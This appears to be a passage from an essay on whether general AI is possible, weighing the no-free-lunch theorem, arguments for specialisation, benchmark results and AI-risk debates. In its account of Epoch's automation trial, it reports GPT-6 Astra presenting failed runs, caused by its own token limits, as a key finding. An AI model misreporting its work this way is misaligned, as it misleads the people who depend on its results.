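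A system that can run any program cannot necessarily find the right program from examples. A laptop with enough memory can run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. For learning, Hassabis's claim is too strong if he meant it literally. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that defeats it, and extra time, memory or data would not help. This does not undermine Hassabis's more modest point that a system can specialise in the problems of the actual world and still be extremely broad.

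### The case for specialisation

Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors set out the position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that people don't have universal intelligence and can't learn every computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They argue that people's intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

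The point about the tiny share is correct, but it applies to every finite system. Nearly all possible labellings have no short description, so specialised systems can't learn them from examples either. The point therefore gives no reason to prefer a specialised AI to a broad one.

Goldfeder and colleagues first use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They cite Wolpert and Macready's version, which concerns optimisation, and then give an argument they present as a restatement of it. They argue that a system that directs finite energy towards a finite set of tasks will do better than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

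This is really a separate argument. The theorem involves no limit on energy, and a learner with unlimited computing power still averages 1.5 out of 3 on the three-bit table. Nor does the theorem favour specialists, since they have the same average as everyone else. The resource argument needs its own support, and Goldfeder and colleagues offer several kinds in a section called "Why Specialization Wins":

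- In ecology, a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Competition between firms also removes those that perform too poorly, and the paper expects the same to happen to AI models that are too costly or inaccurate.
- Training on several tasks at once can cause negative transfer. Many large models send each input to a specialised subset of their weights, which the paper takes as an acknowledgement of this limit.
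- Planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case. An agent that handles only a restricted set of environments and goals can avoid the worst cases.
- AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein structure by concentrating on that one problem.

They do not conclude that generality is bad, and they agree with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on knowledge of a domain. They think engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

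This distinction between knowledge and focus makes their position compatible with much of the evidence from architecture reuse. ESMC, for example, is a general kind of network trained only on proteins, so they would predict its success. Joint training and weight transfer are better tests of their claim.

Some of the support for the claim that general intelligence is impossible is weak. A general system can avoid the worst cases in planning if it first recognises what kind of problem it faces. AlphaFold's main rivals in 2021 were other methods for predicting protein structure, so its success showed that it was the best specialist, but not that it would have beaten a general system with the same resources.

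Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue for specialists, reasoning that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem. But one algorithm may fit problems from many subjects. Their main prediction, based partly on the theorem, is that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at folding proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization". This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because almost any successful general network will have some internal division of labour. For example, the mixture of experts that Tong and colleagues trained showed both division and sharing.

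### How much the tasks have in common

The resource argument works only if tasks share little or nothing. Suppose that mastering a task takes 120 units of computing, 60 for groundwork that every task needs and 60 for the task itself. With 1,000 units, it is possible to train eight specialists, each on one task. A general system needs the groundwork only once, so it can master 15 tasks with the same amount of computing. If the tasks had no groundwork in common, either approach would cover eight tasks, and if learning one task also interfered with another, the general system would do worse than the specialists.

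An endless list of such tasks would exhaust any finite resources, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right about that case. But solving infinitely many problems doesn't always require infinite resources, since a short addition program can compute any of infinitely many sums.

The argument would still hold for the tasks people care about if there were evidence that negative transfer persists as networks grow, or that specialists beat general models given the same total resources, including those needed to train a specialist for every task. Experiments have found some of each, such as the robots that did worse after training on pooled data, and the methods fitted to one large table that still beat pretrained models. But these results vary by domain, and in one of the robot experiments, training a specialist for every task took far more steps than joint training for a similar improvement.

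The motto of Goldfeder and colleagues is that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for different AIs. In *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, Linford (2026) reports that OpenAI had a laboratory make 322 proteins with shapes designed by GPT-6.2, and 35 of them attached to their targets. This doesn't settle whether protein work needs a specialised system, because it doesn't show how many successes such a system would have achieved at the same cost. Language models have had mixed results with laundry, but they now rank above every architecture designed for robot control, which counts against the claim that laundry needs a specialist.

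Steve Byrnes argues in *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to the 2022 interview, that a general system might not need to fold proteins itself. If an AI were as general as a very competent person and didn't know how to fold proteins, he says, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading papers and try to invent it. Byrnes grants that folding proteins, directing traffic and producing chemicals have no obvious skills in common, but he argues that figuring out what kind of system would solve each problem, and then building it, takes many of the same skills in each case.

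Some robot control systems already combine general and specialised models in a simple way, using a language model to supervise a pretrained controller. The specialised controller is still useful, but the combined system can handle a wider range of tasks than either part alone.

### What people mean by "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues would probably call such a combination specialised, since they recommend building strong specialists and composing them into larger systems. Byrnes would call it general, because he sees the prototype of AGI as an AI that can use many tools and other AIs, and can build more when the existing ones are not enough.

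The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is also very broad. It means AI that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They want researchers to measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Hassabis's definition of AGI is narrower in some respects. At Davos in January 2026, he described it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the highest levels of creativity, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks only for AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer.

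| What the AI must be able to do | Position | Does the theorem rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Every computable task | Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as a goal | Yes |
| Everything the human mind can do | Hassabis calls this AGI | No, since people can do it |
| Most intellectual computer work, at expert level | Mollick calls this AGI | No |
| Learn to beat people at any human task, and learn other useful tasks | Goldfeder and colleagues want this but won't call it general | No, if the useful tasks are limited enough |

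Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities because they think it is inconsistent to call those abilities general. They do not claim that AI with human breadth is impossible. To the objection that this is only semantics, they reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, and that treating people as the model of generality leads researchers to aim too low.

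That is a reasonable complaint about terminology, but it weakens the argument from the theorem. The theorem is about learning, so it rules out both a system that adapts well to every possible task and one that starts out good at all of them. It doesn't rule out Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, but only because the definition is limited to human and useful tasks, and the same limit would exempt AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined. They also write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, which helps only if the tasks have something in common.

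### Current systems are broad but uneven

LeCun's other objections to language models don't depend on the theorem. At Davos he said that they had succeeded because "language is easy", and that human-level AI would need to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Hassabis also thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that later in the year Hassabis told Google's I/O conference that AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun suggested that existing language models weren't intelligent at all. LeCun thinks intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

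Recent results make it harder to claim that general intelligence is impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model also scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that Anthropic posted a formal proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, in November 2026 and credited it to a Claude model. Roughly, VP ≠ VNP means that some polynomials are easy to define but take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

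Such proofs also bear on the specialisation paper's argument that the errors of next-token predictors accumulate as the output gets longer. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. But a proof checker reports mistakes, so the model can try again.

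The same generation of models falls short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six of these models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

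*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some failures from the previous round in more detail. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. But Epoch dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

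Freelance work shows a similar but shrinking gap. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work with that of a paid professional on real projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

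Mollick says Fable 5.2 is only "almost" AGI, by his limited definition, because its abilities are still too uneven. But this unevenness is poor evidence for the specialisation claim. That claim predicts gaps between subjects, such as proteins and text, whereas Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require judgement. Epoch also compared the models with its own employees, and the fact that a person can beat a general AI at designing charts doesn't show that a specialised AI would.

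The top models' performance varies by subject, but the differences are fairly small. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest mathematics score on Epoch's indexes, 170, but trails Fable 5.1, also a generalist, in software engineering by 164 to 167.

### From the theorem to AI risk

Richards's argument led him to conclude that AI is less dangerous than many people fear. He said an AI that is very good at writing code might not be good at other things, so he was less concerned about AI that rapidly improves itself. He also doubted that such an AI would be particularly good at manipulating people. In a later interview, which Krohn (2023) introduces in *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards*, he still held that AGI isn't a real concept and that AI poses no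 existential risk.

The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. Programming and persuasion are only two tasks, and a limit on performance across all possible tasks doesn't prevent one system from being good at both. The theorem also applies to people. Byrnes points out that people, whatever the limits of their brains, live on every continent and have walked on the moon and invented nuclear weapons. A learner can therefore be dangerous without being able to learn every possible task.

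A dangerous system could be quite narrow. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. A system with that skill and few others could do serious damage, possibly without needing to persuade anyone.

A combination of specialists can also have broad abilities. Richards himself imagined a coding AI that creates other AIs with different abilities, and Byrnes replied that he would "absolutely 100%" call such a system an AGI. The same issue applies to the composed systems that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. Even if each specialist seems harmless when tested separately, the combination may be able to do things that none of its parts can.

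Broad transfer doesn't show that an AI will be dangerous, either. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate. Byrnes is far more worried, and in his reply to Richards he put the chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years at well above 10%. But he also separates ability from aims. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learns to play chess at a superhuman level, and with a different reward it would learn to play suicide chess, which has the opposite goal, just as well.

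LeCun finds this separation reassuring, while Byrnes worries that nobody knows which rewards would give a very capable AI safe aims. The transfer experiments can't settle that disagreement because they measured how well and how quickly networks learn, not what a capable system would try to do or whether people could stop it.
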